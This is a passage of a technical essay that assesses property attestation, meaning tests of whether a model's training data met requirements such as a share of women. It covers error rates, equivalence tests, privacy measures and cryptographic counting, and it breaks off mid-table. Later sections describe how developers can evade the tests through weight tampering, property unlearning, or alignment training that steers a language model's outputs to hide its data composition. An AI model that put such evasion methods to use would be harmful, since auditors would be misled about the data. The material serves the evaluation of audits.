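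The two approaches differ most when the evidence is poor. For census data with a required 50% women and the same window from 0.4 to 0.6, Duddu and colleagues' test is not much better than guessing. If the FRR is held at 5%, the FAR is 77%, so most developers pass whether or not their data meets the requirement. Holding the FAR at 5% instead raises the FRR to 87%, and most fail either way. If the hospital wants a pass to count as evidence, it needs the second approach, equivalence testing, because under the first a developer could pass just because the test was too weak to detect anything. It also gives an honest developer a reason to make the test more accurate, such as by disclosing the training settings so that the shadow models match.

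An equivalence test has to limit false accepts for every proportion outside the window, including those just beyond its edges. The strict threshold in the X-ray experiment only limits the average false-accept rate to 5% across four non-compliant proportions (0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8). If the hospital tests equally many models at each proportion and all the false accepts come from 0.3 and 0.7, the rate for those two is 10%. If they all come from one proportion, its rate is 20%. To be safe, the hospital could apply Tong and colleagues' rule separately to the models at 0.3 and at 0.7 and use the higher threshold, but more of the compliant models would then fail.

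A hospital that estimates the proportion directly can use a simpler version, called *two one-sided tests*. It accepts only if the estimate is convincingly above the lower edge of the window and convincingly below the upper edge. Suppose the hospital sets the edges at 35% and 65%, and its estimate has a typical error of about 3 percentage points, as Suri and Evans's regression for the X-rays did. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true value, limiting false accepts to 5% requires a margin of about 1.6 typical errors, or 5 points, so the hospital accepts any estimate between 40% and 60%. A developer with 35% women then passes about 5% of the time, one with 40% about half the time, and one with 50% almost always.

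The same calculation shows when a test cannot work. For the share of women in the census data, the typical error was about 23 points, so the margin would be about 38 points on each side. The window is only 30 points wide, so no estimate could be far enough from both edges, and the hospital would have to reject every developer. It could instead widen the window, find better evidence or accept that it cannot tell from the weights whether the data had the required property.

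## Why error rates differ across the range of proportions

If the hospital required about 70% women instead of about 50%, the same test on the same X-rays would have an equal-error rate (EER) of 3% instead of 21%. The table gives the EER that Duddu and colleagues measured at every required value in their four tests.

| Required proportion | Census, share of women | Census, share of white people | X-rays, share of women | Citation network (required average degree) |
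|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | | |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | | 0.02 (9) |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 (10) |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.16 (11) |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 (12) |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.10 (13) |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.07 (14) |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.08 (15) |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.00 (16) |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.26 | | 0.00 (17) |
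| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | | |

The degrees in the last column are on the citation network's own scale and do not correspond to the proportions on the left. Most windows include the neighbouring value on each side. At the ends of the range, each census window contains one value, and each window for the other two tests contains two.

Both census tests make no errors at the ends of the range and are close to guessing in the middle. Duddu and colleagues say this is because the first-layer weights are easier to tell apart when the required value is near an end, and they cite Suri and Evans. But Suri and Evans's own results mostly don't support this explanation. They trained classifiers to separate models with many different pairs of proportions, and found that accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the two. Models trained on data with 20% and 30% women were about as hard to tell apart as models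 trained on data with 50% and 60%.

Tests reached 75% accuracy on average only when the two proportions differed by at least 0.2 for the X-rays, 0.5 for the share of women in the census and in CelebA, and 0.6 for the share of white people in the census. Duddu and colleagues' test has to separate proportions only 0.1 apart at the edge of each window, which explains why the census tests are weak but not why they are weakest in the middle of the range.

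### Neighbours on one side or on both

A window in the middle of the range has non-compliant neighbours on both sides, while a window at the end has them on only one. A toy model with illustrative numbers shows that this difference alone can produce much of the pattern.

Suppose a test estimates the proportion with normally distributed errors, whose standard deviation is 0.15 whatever the true proportion. The verifier tries it on equally many models at each of the proportions 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. If the window is {0, 0.1}, the two error rates are equal when the verifier accepts estimates below about 0.23, and the EER is about 12%. If the window is {0.4, 0.5, 0.6}, they are equal when the verifier accepts estimates between about 0.29 and 0.71, and the EER is about 23%, nearly twice as high even though the estimates are just as accurate.

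The false-accept rates at each distance from the window show where the difference comes from:

| Distance from the window | {0, 0.1}: non-compliant proportions | Models accepted | {0.4, 0.5, 0.6}: non-compliant proportions | Models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 59% | 0.3 and 0.7 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 33% | 0.2 and 0.8 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 13% | 0.1 and 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 4% | 0 and 1 | 3% |
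| 0.5 or more | 0.6 to 1 | under 1% | none | |
| Average | | 12% | | 23% |

At any given distance, the middle window has slightly fewer false accepts than the end window. Its average false-accept rate is higher because it has two proportions at each distance and none far away. The end window has five distant proportions that are almost impossible to confuse with it, and they lower its average.

In both tests, a developer just outside the window passes more than half the time, even when the average false-accept rate is 12%. A low EER at the end of the range may therefore mean only that the evaluation included many easy cases.

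The X-ray results fit this explanation well. The candidates run from 0.2 to 0.8, so the windows for required proportions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 all reach an end of the range, and their EERs are between 2% and 5%. The windows for 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have neighbours on both sides, and their EERs are 9%, 21% and 25%. The EER falls sharply from 25% at 0.6 to 3% at 0.7 because {0.5, 0.6, 0.7} has a neighbour at 0.8, while {0.6, 0.7, 0.8} has no neighbour above it. In the citation network, the four windows that reach an end have EERs of at most 2%, and the other five have EERs of 7% to 19%.

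### What widening the window does

The next table gives the scores that Duddu and colleagues used to choose between narrow and wide windows. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Each cell lists the score for the required proportion alone, followed by the score for the window that includes its neighbours.

| Required proportion | X-rays, share of women | Census, share of women | Census, share of white people |
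|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| 0.1 | | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.74 → 0.91 | 0.70 → 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 → 0.99 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.67 → 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 → 0.99 | 0.53 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.72 → 0.88 | 0.83 → 0.96 |
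| 0.9 | | 0.77 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| 1.0 | | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.75 |

For the X-rays, widening the window raised the score to 0.99 at proportions of 0.3 and 0.7, where the wider window reaches an end of the range and has neighbours on only one side. It helped less at 0.4 and 0.5, where the window still has neighbours on both sides. In the citation network, the largest gain was at a required degree of 12, where the score rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

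Widening isn't always an improvement. The score fell at 0.3 and 0.6 in both census tests, and at 0 and 1 it fell sharply.

### Splitting the test in two

The X-ray figures also suggest that the higher error rates in the middle of the range are partly due to the classifier used. Removing {0.2, 0.3} and {0.7, 0.8} from the seven candidate proportions leaves 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Duddu and colleagues' classifiers for those two outer windows had EERs of only 3% and 5%. The hospital could run both classifiers and accept a model only if neither places it in an outer window.

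The error rates of this combined test have a ceiling that follows from the published figures, if each proportion supplied equally many test models:

- A non-compliant model gets through only if the classifier for its own side misses it. This happens to 3% of the models on one side and 5% on the other, so the false-accept rate is at most 4%.
- The classifier for {0.2, 0.3} wrongly picks out 3% of the models at the other five proportions. Even if all of those were at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, they would be 5% of the compliant models. The same calculation for {0.7, 0.8} gives about 8%, so the false-reject rate is at most about 13%.

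The single classifier that Duddu and colleagues trained for the middle window rejects 47% of compliant models at a similar false-accept rate. They do not report trying the combination, so its error rates are only calculated, but Suri and Evans's regression supports the same conclusion. Its typical error of three percentage points would give error rates of about 3% to 4% if the hospital accepted estimates between 35% and 65%. The weights of these models therefore seem to contain enough information for a good test, but a single classifier trained to accept the middle and reject both ends apparently fails to extract it.

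The combination would help in the citation network too. The window {12, 13, 14} lies between {9, 10, 11} and {15, 16, 17}, whose EERs are 1% and 0%. A combined test should have error rates of around 2% or less, compared with 10% for the single classifier.

The hospital can lower the error rate further if it worries only about having too few women. It could then require at least 40% women and accept proportions from 0.4 to 0.8. This test is the classifier for {0.2, 0.3} with acceptance and rejection swapped, so its EER is still 3%. The EER is 21% when the test must also exclude developers whose data have too many women, so a buyer should decide whether it needs to exclude them.

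The census tests still have high error rates. Even a requirement of at least 30% women, which has neighbouring proportions on only one side, has an EER of 19%.

### When a group is missing altogether

The toy model fails at the ends of the census range. With the window {0}, it predicts an EER of about 13%, but Duddu and colleagues measured 0%. Something other than the number of neighbours must make these cases easy.

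Suri and Evans noticed the same thing. Their classifier distinguished census models trained on 20% women from those trained on 90% women only 70% of the time. But it almost always recognised a model whose training data had no women or no men, whatever proportion it was compared with. They suggest this is because sex is one of the inputs to the census models.

During training, a first-layer weight changes in proportion to the value of the input it multiplies, so a training set with only one sex can leave a clear pattern that a classifier could learn to recognise. Suppose the column for sex holds 1 for women and 0 for men. If the training set has no women, that input is always 0, and its weights keep their random starting values. If the training set has no men, the input is always 1, and each of its weights changes by exactly as much as the neuron's bias. A training set with 10% women produces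 neither pattern, because the weights for sex change, but by different amounts from the biases. Nobody has checked whether the attestation classifier uses these patterns, but Duddu and colleagues gave it the first-layer weights, where the patterns would appear.

This would explain why merging the ends of the range with their neighbours lowered the score so much. When Duddu and colleagues widened the window for an all-white training set to include 0.9, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.75. The classifier could no longer rely on the sign of a missing group, because it now had to accept models without that sign and still reject models whose training data was 80% white.

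The toy model predicts an EER of about 11% for {0, 0.1, 0.2} and 19% for {0.1, 0.2, 0.3}, because the first window has neighbours on only one side. The table of EERs shows the reverse order in both census tests, with 19% and 14% for women and 19% and 10% for white people. If a test can recognise a complete absence at once, that would also explain the reversal, because {0.1, 0.2, 0.3} would have no confusable neighbour below it and would behave like a window at the end of the range.

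Having the attribute as an input isn't enough, however. The Texas hospital models that Suri and colleagues tested also had sex among their inputs, and the weight-based classifier averaged 51.3% accuracy over ten comparisons between half-female data and data with another proportion of women. If it had always been right in the one comparison where the other data had no women, and had guessed in the other nine, it would have averaged 55%. So in this case it did not reliably detect even a complete absence of women.

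For CelebA, whose inputs are photographs, Suri and Evans found that accuracy at the extreme proportions was far from perfect. They think a network that builds its own features from an image may not represent a person's sex or age explicitly. The candidate proportions for the X-ray data range only from 0.2 to 0.8, so both groups are always present, and a missing group can't explain the good results near those ends.

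The perfect scores at 0 and 1 show a verifier only that the test can detect whether a group appears in the data at all. The test may still be unable to distinguish 10% women from 30%.

### What a small sample can reveal

Another possible reason the tests do worse at middle proportions is that a small sample gives a more accurate estimate when the true proportion is near 0 or 1. The expected squared error from counting *n* records is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true proportion. This error is largest at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1.

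A test might have to decide from ten records whether the proportion of women is 0 or 0.1, when both are equally likely. If any of the ten is a woman, the answer must be 0.1. If none is, the best guess is 0, which is wrong when the sample came from the 10% population. A sample from that population contains no women with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so overall accuracy is about 83%. If the proportions are instead 0.4 and 0.5, the best rule is to guess 0.5 when at least five of the ten are women, and it is right only about 63% of the time.

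Most of this advantage disappears once neither proportion is zero. With ten records, 0.1 can be distinguished from 0.2 with 68% accuracy, only five points better than 0.4 from 0.5. That difference is consistent with Suri and Evans's finding that accuracy was roughly the same for equal gaps, but it is too small to explain the large differences between EERs.

The argument also applies only if the test recovers about as much information from a network as a small sample would provide. The training sets themselves were large enough that chance variation was minor. With 3,200 census records, the chance variation in the share of women is less than one percentage point even at 0.5, where it is largest. The test is inaccurate mainly because it recovers so little information about that share from the network, and there is no general reason why this limit should follow the formula for random samples.

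### The accuracy bound and the effective sample size

Suri and Evans designed the effective sample size to compare tests on different pairs of proportions. An accuracy of 95% is more impressive if the proportions are 0.5 and 0.52 than if they are 0.5 and 1.

They began with an upper limit on the accuracy of any test that sees *n* records. Let α₀ be the smaller proportion and α₁ the larger, and let *r* be the larger of the two ratios

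α₀/α₁ and (1 − α₁)/(1 − α₀).

The bound is then

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · √(1 − *r*ⁿ).

The proof has three steps:

1. With two equally likely distributions, no test can have an accuracy above ½ + ½δ. Here δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.
2. A standard inequality limits δ to √(1 − e^(−D)), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two samples of *n* records. This is *n* times the divergence for one record.
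3. The divergence for one record is the average of the logarithm of a ratio, which measures how much more likely that record is under one distribution than under the other. Suri and Evans replace this average with the largest value it could take, which is −ln *r* for one of the two directions in which the divergence can be measured.

They then run the formula backwards. If a test achieves an accuracy of ω, they set the bound equal to ω and solve for *n*. The result is the effective sample size,

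*n*_leaked = ln(4ω(1 − ω)) / ln *r*.

For proportions of 0.5 and 0.52 and an accuracy of 95%, the ratios are 0.5/0.52 = 0.9615 and 0.48/0.5 = 0.96, so *r* is 0.9615. The numerator is ln(4 × 0.95 × 0.05) = ln 0.19 = −1.66 and the denominator is ln 0.9615 = −0.0392, so *n*_leaked is about 42. For proportions of 0.5 and 1, *n*_leaked is between 2 and 3 at the same accuracy.

The figure of 42 is much too low as an estimate of how many records the task really takes. To separate 0.5 from 0.52 with 95% accuracy, someone counting women would set the threshold at 0.51. The typical error of the count would have to be so small that 0.01 is 1.645 times as large, which gives

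*n* = (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.01)² ≈ 6,800.

With only 42 records, the best accuracy is about 55%. But four records are enough to distinguish a proportion of 0.5 from 1, so the formula is nearly right in that case.

The gap arises in the third step of the proof. When the proportions of women are 0.5 and 0.52, a woman's record is slightly more likely under 0.52 and a man's is slightly more likely under 0.5. Over many records, these differences almost cancel. The average divergence is 0.0008 per record, but the proof uses 0.0392, as if every record were a woman's. When one proportion is 0, every record from that distribution is a man's and gives the same evidence, so nothing cancels and the third step creates no gap.

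The bound is therefore loosest in the middle of the range. For ten records it even puts the pairs in the wrong order:

| Proportions | Best possible accuracy | Suri and Evans's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 83% | 90% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 68% | 92% |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 63% | 96% |

The bound is still valid because it never falls below the true accuracy, but *n*_leaked is only a lower limit on the number of records. Suri and colleagues describe it as a minimum, although they also call it equivalent to drawing that many samples and use it to standardise comparisons between pairs. It isn't reliable for those comparisons because it understates the difficulty of the middle pairs far more than that of the extreme ones.

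For the X-ray data, Suri and Evans gave the same regression an effective sample size of 15 when it chose between two proportions and 269 when it estimated the proportion directly. The second figure comes from the separate formula for squared errors, which is exact for a random sample. A regression with a typical error of three percentage points should separate 0.4 from 0.5 about 94% of the time. Matching that by counting women would take roughly 250 records, but the bound gives only about 8. The looseness of the bound therefore probably explains most of the difference between 15 and 269. Suri and Evans also concluded that most of their tests revealed no more than a sample of two records would. The tests were weak, but the loose bound makes them look weaker than they were.

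### Estimates that are pulled towards the middle

Errors follow a different pattern when a verifier estimates the proportion by regression. Suri and Evans found that the squared error was lowest near 0.5, where Duddu and colleagues' classifiers did worst. The two findings are compatible because a regression trained to minimise squared error predicts values near the middle of the range when the evidence is poor, and those predictions are close to correct when the true proportion is near 0.5.

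As an extreme example, a regression that always predicts 0.5, whatever model it is given, has a squared error of zero when the true proportion is 0.5 and of 0.25 when it is 0 or 1. Its error is lowest in the middle of the range even though it can't distinguish any proportion from any other.

Real regressions do this in part. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the weights give a noisy reading of the proportion, with a noise variance of 0.1 (a typical error of about 0.32). The eleven proportions from 0 to 1 also have a variance of 0.1. The estimate that minimises the squared error is then halfway between the reading and 0.5. This has the following effects:

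- When the true proportion is 0.5, the estimates are centred on 0.5 and the squared error is 0.025.
- When it is 0 or 1, the estimates are centred on 0.25 or 0.75 and the squared error is 0.0875.
- Averaged over all eleven proportions, the squared error is 0.05.

The last figure is close to the 0.053 that Suri and Evans measured for the share of women in the census. If the verifier used the same readings to test for {0.4, 0.5, 0.6}, the EER would be about 39%, close to the 41% that Duddu and colleagues measured. The same level of noise can therefore give a low squared error in the middle of the range even though a test there is close to guessing.

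Pulling the estimates towards 0.5 halves the distance between the estimates for any two proportions, but it also halves the noise, so the overlap stays the same and the pull itself loses no information. However, treating the estimates as the actual proportions can cause errors. If the hospital accepted every estimate between 0.35 and 0.65, a model trained on 80% women would pass almost half the time in this example, and one trained only on women would pass about a quarter of the time. The hospital should instead set its limits using the regression's estimates for shadow models of known composition.

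### Asymmetries without an explanation

Under all of these explanations, error rates should be symmetric around 0.5, but they often aren't. The X-ray windows centred on 0.4 and 0.6 have the same number of neighbours in the same positions, but their EERs are 9% and 25%. For the share of white people in the census, the EER is 23% at 0.3 and 32% at 0.7.

In the citation network, the EER is 19% for a required degree of 12 and 7% for 14. Suri and Evans also found that higher degrees were easier to detect in that network. One might expect the opposite, since a change from 16 to 17 links is proportionally smaller than a change from 9 to 10. They speculate that such asymmetries could come from biases in how networks learn or from the particular tests.

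The differences between datasets are no better understood. One possible explanation is the correlation between the property and what the model predicts. But when Suri and colleagues reversed the X-ray task, so that the property was the share of younger patients, accuracy changed even though the correlation stayed the same. The KL test's average accuracy rose from 94.5% to 99.8%, while the weight-based classifier's fell from 95.2% to 75.2%.

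In the same experiment, the KL test was not always weaker in the middle of the range. For the share of younger patients, its accuracy at separating 0.5 from other proportions hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across the alternatives. For the share of women in the census, the standard deviation was 17.9 points. When a test can measure a proportion precisely, it can easily separate even the closest proportions, so its accuracy depends little on where in the range they fall.

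The shape of the curve is unknown for language models because Huang and colleagues did not test proportions at either end of the range.

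## What privacy measures and tampering do to the test

The error rates that Duddu and colleagues measured apply to an honest prover who trained the model in the ordinary way and handed it over unchanged. A developer who departs from this for a good reason, such as protecting patients' privacy, can still interfere with the test. Most of the evidence comes from research on preventing property inference, and methods that succeed at this often make a verifier's job harder.

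### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. The developer caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. A number called ε measures the protection, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Adding noise protects individual patients, but the share of women is a property of the whole group. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) explain in *QuanText* that the noise usually averages to zero, so over many records it largely cancels out and leaves the proportions close to their original values.

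Duddu and colleagues argue that differential privacy need not hurt a verifier who knows its settings, because the verifier can train the shadow models the same way. They even expect attestation to work better with differential privacy. For this they rely on an experiment by Suri and colleagues rather than their own. Suri and colleagues repeated their KL test for the share of women in the training data, this time on census models trained with differential privacy. The table gives the average distinguishing accuracy, along with results for resampling, another privacy measure.

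| Privacy measure | Ordinary shadow models | Shadow models trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1.0 | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.12 | 73.4% | 91.5% |
| Resampling by discarding records | 56.7% | 80.4% |
| Resampling by duplicating records | 51.9% | not reported |

A verifier who doesn't know about the privacy noise does much worse. At ε = 1.0, the average of the false-accept and false-reject rates rises from 17.5% to 30.7%. The increase could come from either rate, because the noise makes both compliant and non-compliant models differ from the shadow models.

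Matching the settings more than makes up for the loss in accuracy, as Duddu and colleagues argue. The effective sample size, however, rose from 4.2 records to 4.8 at ε = 0.12 but fell to 2.9 at ε = 1.0. For any pair of proportions, accuracy and effective sample size rise and fall together, so at ε = 1.0 the test must have become less accurate at some comparisons even though it improved on average. If those were the close ones, such as 50% against 40%, the hospital would be worse off, because it needs to distinguish neighbouring proportions.

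The evidence also covers only one property of one dataset, and it comes from a test of the model's outputs, whereas Duddu and colleagues' classifier reads the weights. The hospital would also have to rely on the developer to report ε truthfully. The privacy measure lowered the income models' own accuracy from 77.9% to 77.0% at ε = 1.0 and to 75.6% at ε = 0.12.

### Changes to the training data

A developer who wants to hide that 70% of the patients were women can discard female records until the two groups are the same size. In Suri and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the KL test's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing, and the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on their own task.

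For the hospital, this is mostly not an error. The records that the network learned from really are half female, so the test should accept the model. However, duplicating male records balances the number of records without balancing the number of patients. If the hospital counts distinct patients, the test will falsely accept many models trained on duplicated records.

Training the shadow models with the same resampling raised accuracy on the census data from 56.7% to 80.4%. The most likely clue is the size of the training set, since a developer who starts with unbalanced data has to discard more of it. A hospital using such a test could wrongly reject a developer for having once held unbalanced data, even though the training data complied.

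Routine processing can have similar effects. Stock and colleagues tested models that classify faces by gender, where the property was the racial mix of the training photographs. Adding random noise to the photographs cut the accuracy of property inference from 86.5% to 52%, but it also made the gender classifier 13 percentage points less accurate. Mirroring the photographs, a common way to enlarge a small dataset, cut the accuracy of property inference to 76.5% and made the gender classifier 3.1 points more accurate. An honest developer might well do this for reasons unrelated to privacy. The shadow models did not have the same processing. Stock and colleagues expect that matching it would restore some of the lost accuracy, but they did not try.

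### Changes to a finished model

Stock and colleagues also designed *property unlearning*, which adjusts a finished model until a particular property classifier can no longer identify which kind of data the model was trained on. They tested it on models trained on handwritten digits with or without added noise, census data with 50% or 33% women, and photographs of white or non-white people. Before unlearning, the classifiers were right at least 99.3% of the time. Afterwards, their scores clustered around 0.5, and the models lost less than one point of accuracy on average.

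(The 99.3% for the census is surprisingly high for such similar proportions. Stock and colleagues seem to have trained the shadow models and the models under test on the same two samples of people, so the classifier may have recognised the samples and not just the share of women.)

The treatment works reliably only against the classifier it was designed for. Stock and colleagues put 200 digit models through 15 rounds of unlearning, each against a different classifier, and then tested them with classifiers not used in the unlearning. The average score was close to 0.5, but some classifiers still identified the property correctly for nearly every model, while others were confidently wrong, which would produce both false accepts and false rejects. If the hospital's classifier instead gave every treated model a score of 0.5, the hospital would accept all of them or reject all of them, depending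 on its threshold.

To find out why, they compared two classifiers trained the same way on the same shadow models. The two relied on noticeably different weights. A hospital could therefore train several classifiers and treat strong disagreement between them as a warning sign.

*Fair fine-tuning* reduces the accuracy gap between groups, which a loss test can exploit. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, takes a model trained on one group only and trains it further on records from the other group. This training adds a penalty for violating *equalized odds*, the requirement that true-positive and false-positive rates be the same for both groups. An income model trained only on Californian men had a gap of 14.3 percentage points between its accuracy for men and for women. After fair fine-tuning, the average gap over ten runs was 2.5 points, while accuracy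 for men fell from 79.6% to 75.7%. With differential privacy, the gap was still between 13.2 and 13.8 points.

Naidu supports the method with a bound,

advantage ≤ Δ_EO · *W*,

where Δ_EO is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, and *W* measures how much the mix of men and women differs between the two candidate distributions. The idea behind the proof is simple. Among people with the same true label, suppose the model predicts a high income for a share *P* of the men and *P* + δ of the women. In a test set where a fraction *s* of these people are women, the overall rate is *P* + δ*s*. Moving to another test set changes this only by δ times the change in *s*, so a model that treats the sexes alike gives the same rate on both.

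However, this bound limits how differently one model behaves on two test sets, whereas the advantage in Suri and Evans's game measures how well a tester can tell apart models with different training data. The bound does not guarantee that property inference will fail, because a tester with good shadow models might reliably distinguish a gap of 2.5 points from a gap of zero. Naidu did not test classifiers that take a model's weights as input.

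A verifier who relies on accuracy gaps mainly risks a false accept, because a model trained mostly on men could look balanced. But by then the developer has also trained it on women's records, and if the hospital counts those, the data may comply after all. Most of the reduction in the gap came from the new records, since the gap still fell to 4.2 points without the fairness penalty. Naidu also found that when the original training data were 90% male, the gap was at most 1.6 points even without fine-tuning, so a test of this kind would have had little to detect.

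Developers routinely train language models further to prefer some responses over others. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* uses this *alignment training* to steer the share of female patients in a medical model's output towards 50%, whatever the share in the training data. The paper tests this on Llama-1, fine-tuned on ChatDoctor dialogues as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the two output-based estimates in chat-completion mode, for two versions of alignment training. Always answering 50% would give an error of about 13 points.

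| | No alignment training | Direct preference optimization | Group relative policy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting generated patients | 3.5 | 17.4 | 13.6 |
| Word frequencies | 3.3 | 6.9 | 8.2 |

The alignment training made counting useless but hardly changed the quality of the medical answers. Word frequencies remained informative, probably because the training targeted the count and affected word choice only indirectly. Counting also recovered some information on prompts not used in the training, with errors of 11.7 and 7.6 points.

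If the requirement is that half the people in the training data be women, this kind of steering causes false accepts, because a model trained on 30% women appears to comply. A compliant developer could be falsely rejected if they steered the output towards another figure, or if general safety training happened to shift it. The paper acknowledges that the technique could hide things that should be transparent, such as demographic bias in the training data.

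### Tampering with the weights

Before handing over the model, a dishonest prover can also alter the weights that the attestation classifier reads. Duddu and colleagues tested one such attack, in which the prover had no access to the verifier's classifier. They then tried a defence called *adversarial training*, in which the verifier adds tampered models to the classifier's training examples. The table shows how many tampered models passed.

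| Test and window | FAR, ordinary classifier | FAR, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Citation network, all nine windows | 100% | 0% |
| X-rays, 40–60% women | 100% | 0% |
| X-rays, 50–70% women | 28% | 25% |
| Census, 10–30% women | 12% | 4% |
| Census, 40–60% white | 79% | 11% |
| Census, 50–70% white | 31% | 31% |
| Census, 70–90% white | 10% | 19% |
| Census, 80–100% white | 46% | 34% |

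Without the defence, a prover could pass the hospital's test every time. The tampered models for that window were 70% accurate at judging age, compared with 78% for untampered ones, so the hospital might notice the drop. But in most other windows accuracy fell by three percentage points or less, so checking accuracy would not reliably expose tampering.

Duddu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the test robust. That is fair for the citation network and six of the seven X-ray windows, but not for the census. There, the FAR on tampered models was still 5% or more in 16 of the 22 windows, and as high as 35% in two. It nearly doubled in the window for 70–90% white people, an increase they don't explain. Retraining may have led the classifier to rely on patterns that the attack happened to imitate better.

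### The price for honest developers

Adversarial training also changes the classifier's error rate on models that nobody has tampered with. In the citation network, the equal-error rate for an average degree of 11 to 13 rose from 19% to 29%. For census data with 0–20% white people, it rose from 19% to 36%. It changed by two percentage points or less for most X-ray windows and fell slightly for a few census windows.

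A summary figure can understate how much worse the test becomes. In the hospital's own window, the chance that a compliant model outranks a non-compliant one fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, but the false-reject rate at the strict threshold rose from 47% to 57%, and the false-accept rate at the lenient threshold rose from 35% to 41%.

The defence is worth the extra false rejects only if enough non-compliant developers tamper with their models. Suppose a fraction *t* of them do, and the rates in the table hold at the strict threshold. (Duddu and colleagues don't say which threshold they used for those rates.) Without the defence, the overall FAR is 5% of the untampered non-compliant models plus all of the tampered ones, or 5 + 95*t* in percentage points. With it, the FAR is about 5 − 5*t*, so the defence removes about 100*t* points of false accepts and adds 10 points of false rejects. If the two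 errors carry equal weight (*K* = 1), the defence is worthwhile when more than one in ten non-compliant developers tamper. If a point of false accepts counts ten times as much as a point of false rejects, it is worthwhile when more than one in a hundred do.

### Why one failed attack proves little

Adversarial training teaches the classifier to recognise the kind of tampering in its training examples. A prover who knows about the defence can look for another kind, and a FAR of 0% against the first attack doesn't show how well the defence would work against the second. A guarantee would require a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the classifier's decision. Duddu and colleagues offer no such proof, and even with one, a prover could exceed the limit.

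Keeping the verifier's classifier secret gives only limited protection against tampering. Stock and colleagues' results suggest that changes aimed at one classifier often fail against another, which helps a hospital that keeps its classifier private. But in Duddu and colleagues' experiment, tampering succeeded every time in the citation network, even though the tamperer had no access to the verifier's classifier. A regulator that tests hundreds of developers with the same classifier also gives them many chances to learn what passes.

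Many different sets of weights can give a network nearly the same behavior, and the prover chooses which set to hand over. The attestation classifier therefore relies on the assumption that the weights are what ordinary training on the claimed data would have produced. Only a check that does not depend on reading the weights can remove that assumption.

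## Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check

The share of women can also be counted directly. Duddu and colleagues built a cryptographic test that counts the women in the training data and then retrains the model on the same records, all while keeping the records hidden. The test makes no errors if its assumptions hold, but a single run takes 18 to 35 minutes even for very small networks. They therefore suggest that the hospital run the attestation classifier on every model and use the cryptographic test only on some.

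### Counting hidden records

The test relies on *secret sharing*, which splits a number into two shares that each look random. The developer picks the first share at random and chooses the second so that their sum modulo *Q* (the remainder after dividing by *Q*) equals the secret number. Each share goes to a different server. The table shows this for four patients with *Q* = 100. A secret number of 1 means female and 0 means male.

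| Patient | Sex | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| B | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| D | 0 | 61 | 39 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 2 | 85 | 17 |

Server 1 learns nothing from the 37, because patient A would be female if the other share were 64 and male if it were 63. Each server adds up its own column. The two totals make 102, which is 2 modulo 100, so two of the four patients are women. The full procedure hides even this count:

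1. The developer splits the training records and the model's initial weights into shares, and sends one set of shares to each server.
2. The servers add up the shares for sex and compare the hidden total with the requirement. This gives a yes or a no, which is also in shares.
3. The servers jointly train the model on the same shares of the records.
4. Both servers send the hospital their shares of the answer and of the trained weights, and the hospital adds them together.

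If the check only counted women's records, the developer could still train the model on a different dataset. Retraining would show that the model came from the hidden records, but not how many of them were women's. Using the same shares for both steps links the count to the records the model was trained on.

The developer and the hospital can't act as the two servers in this version of the test, because the developer would hold one share of the yes-or-no answer and could turn a no into a yes by flipping that share. Duddu and colleagues therefore assume that the servers are run by two outside companies that follow the procedure and don't pool their shares. Data protection law would forbid pooling, which would let the companies read every record. A single dishonest company could also flip the answer. Some protocols stay secure when a participant cheats, but they need much more computation.

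The error rates of zero follow from these assumptions and were not measured. The test also assumes that the servers' model is the same as the one for sale. Duddu and colleagues have the developer disclose the training settings, and the hospital then checks that both models give the same outputs for arbitrary inputs. That check may be too strict, because training is hard to repeat exactly. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZKBoost* that ordinary computer arithmetic can give different results on different hardware. If the hospital allowed small differences between the models, it would need another threshold, with its own error rates. It could avoid the problem by buying the model that the servers trained.

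### What retraining costs

Duddu and colleagues measured these costs for checking one model, averaged over 20 runs:

| Models and property | Time to count | Time to train | Data exchanged in training |
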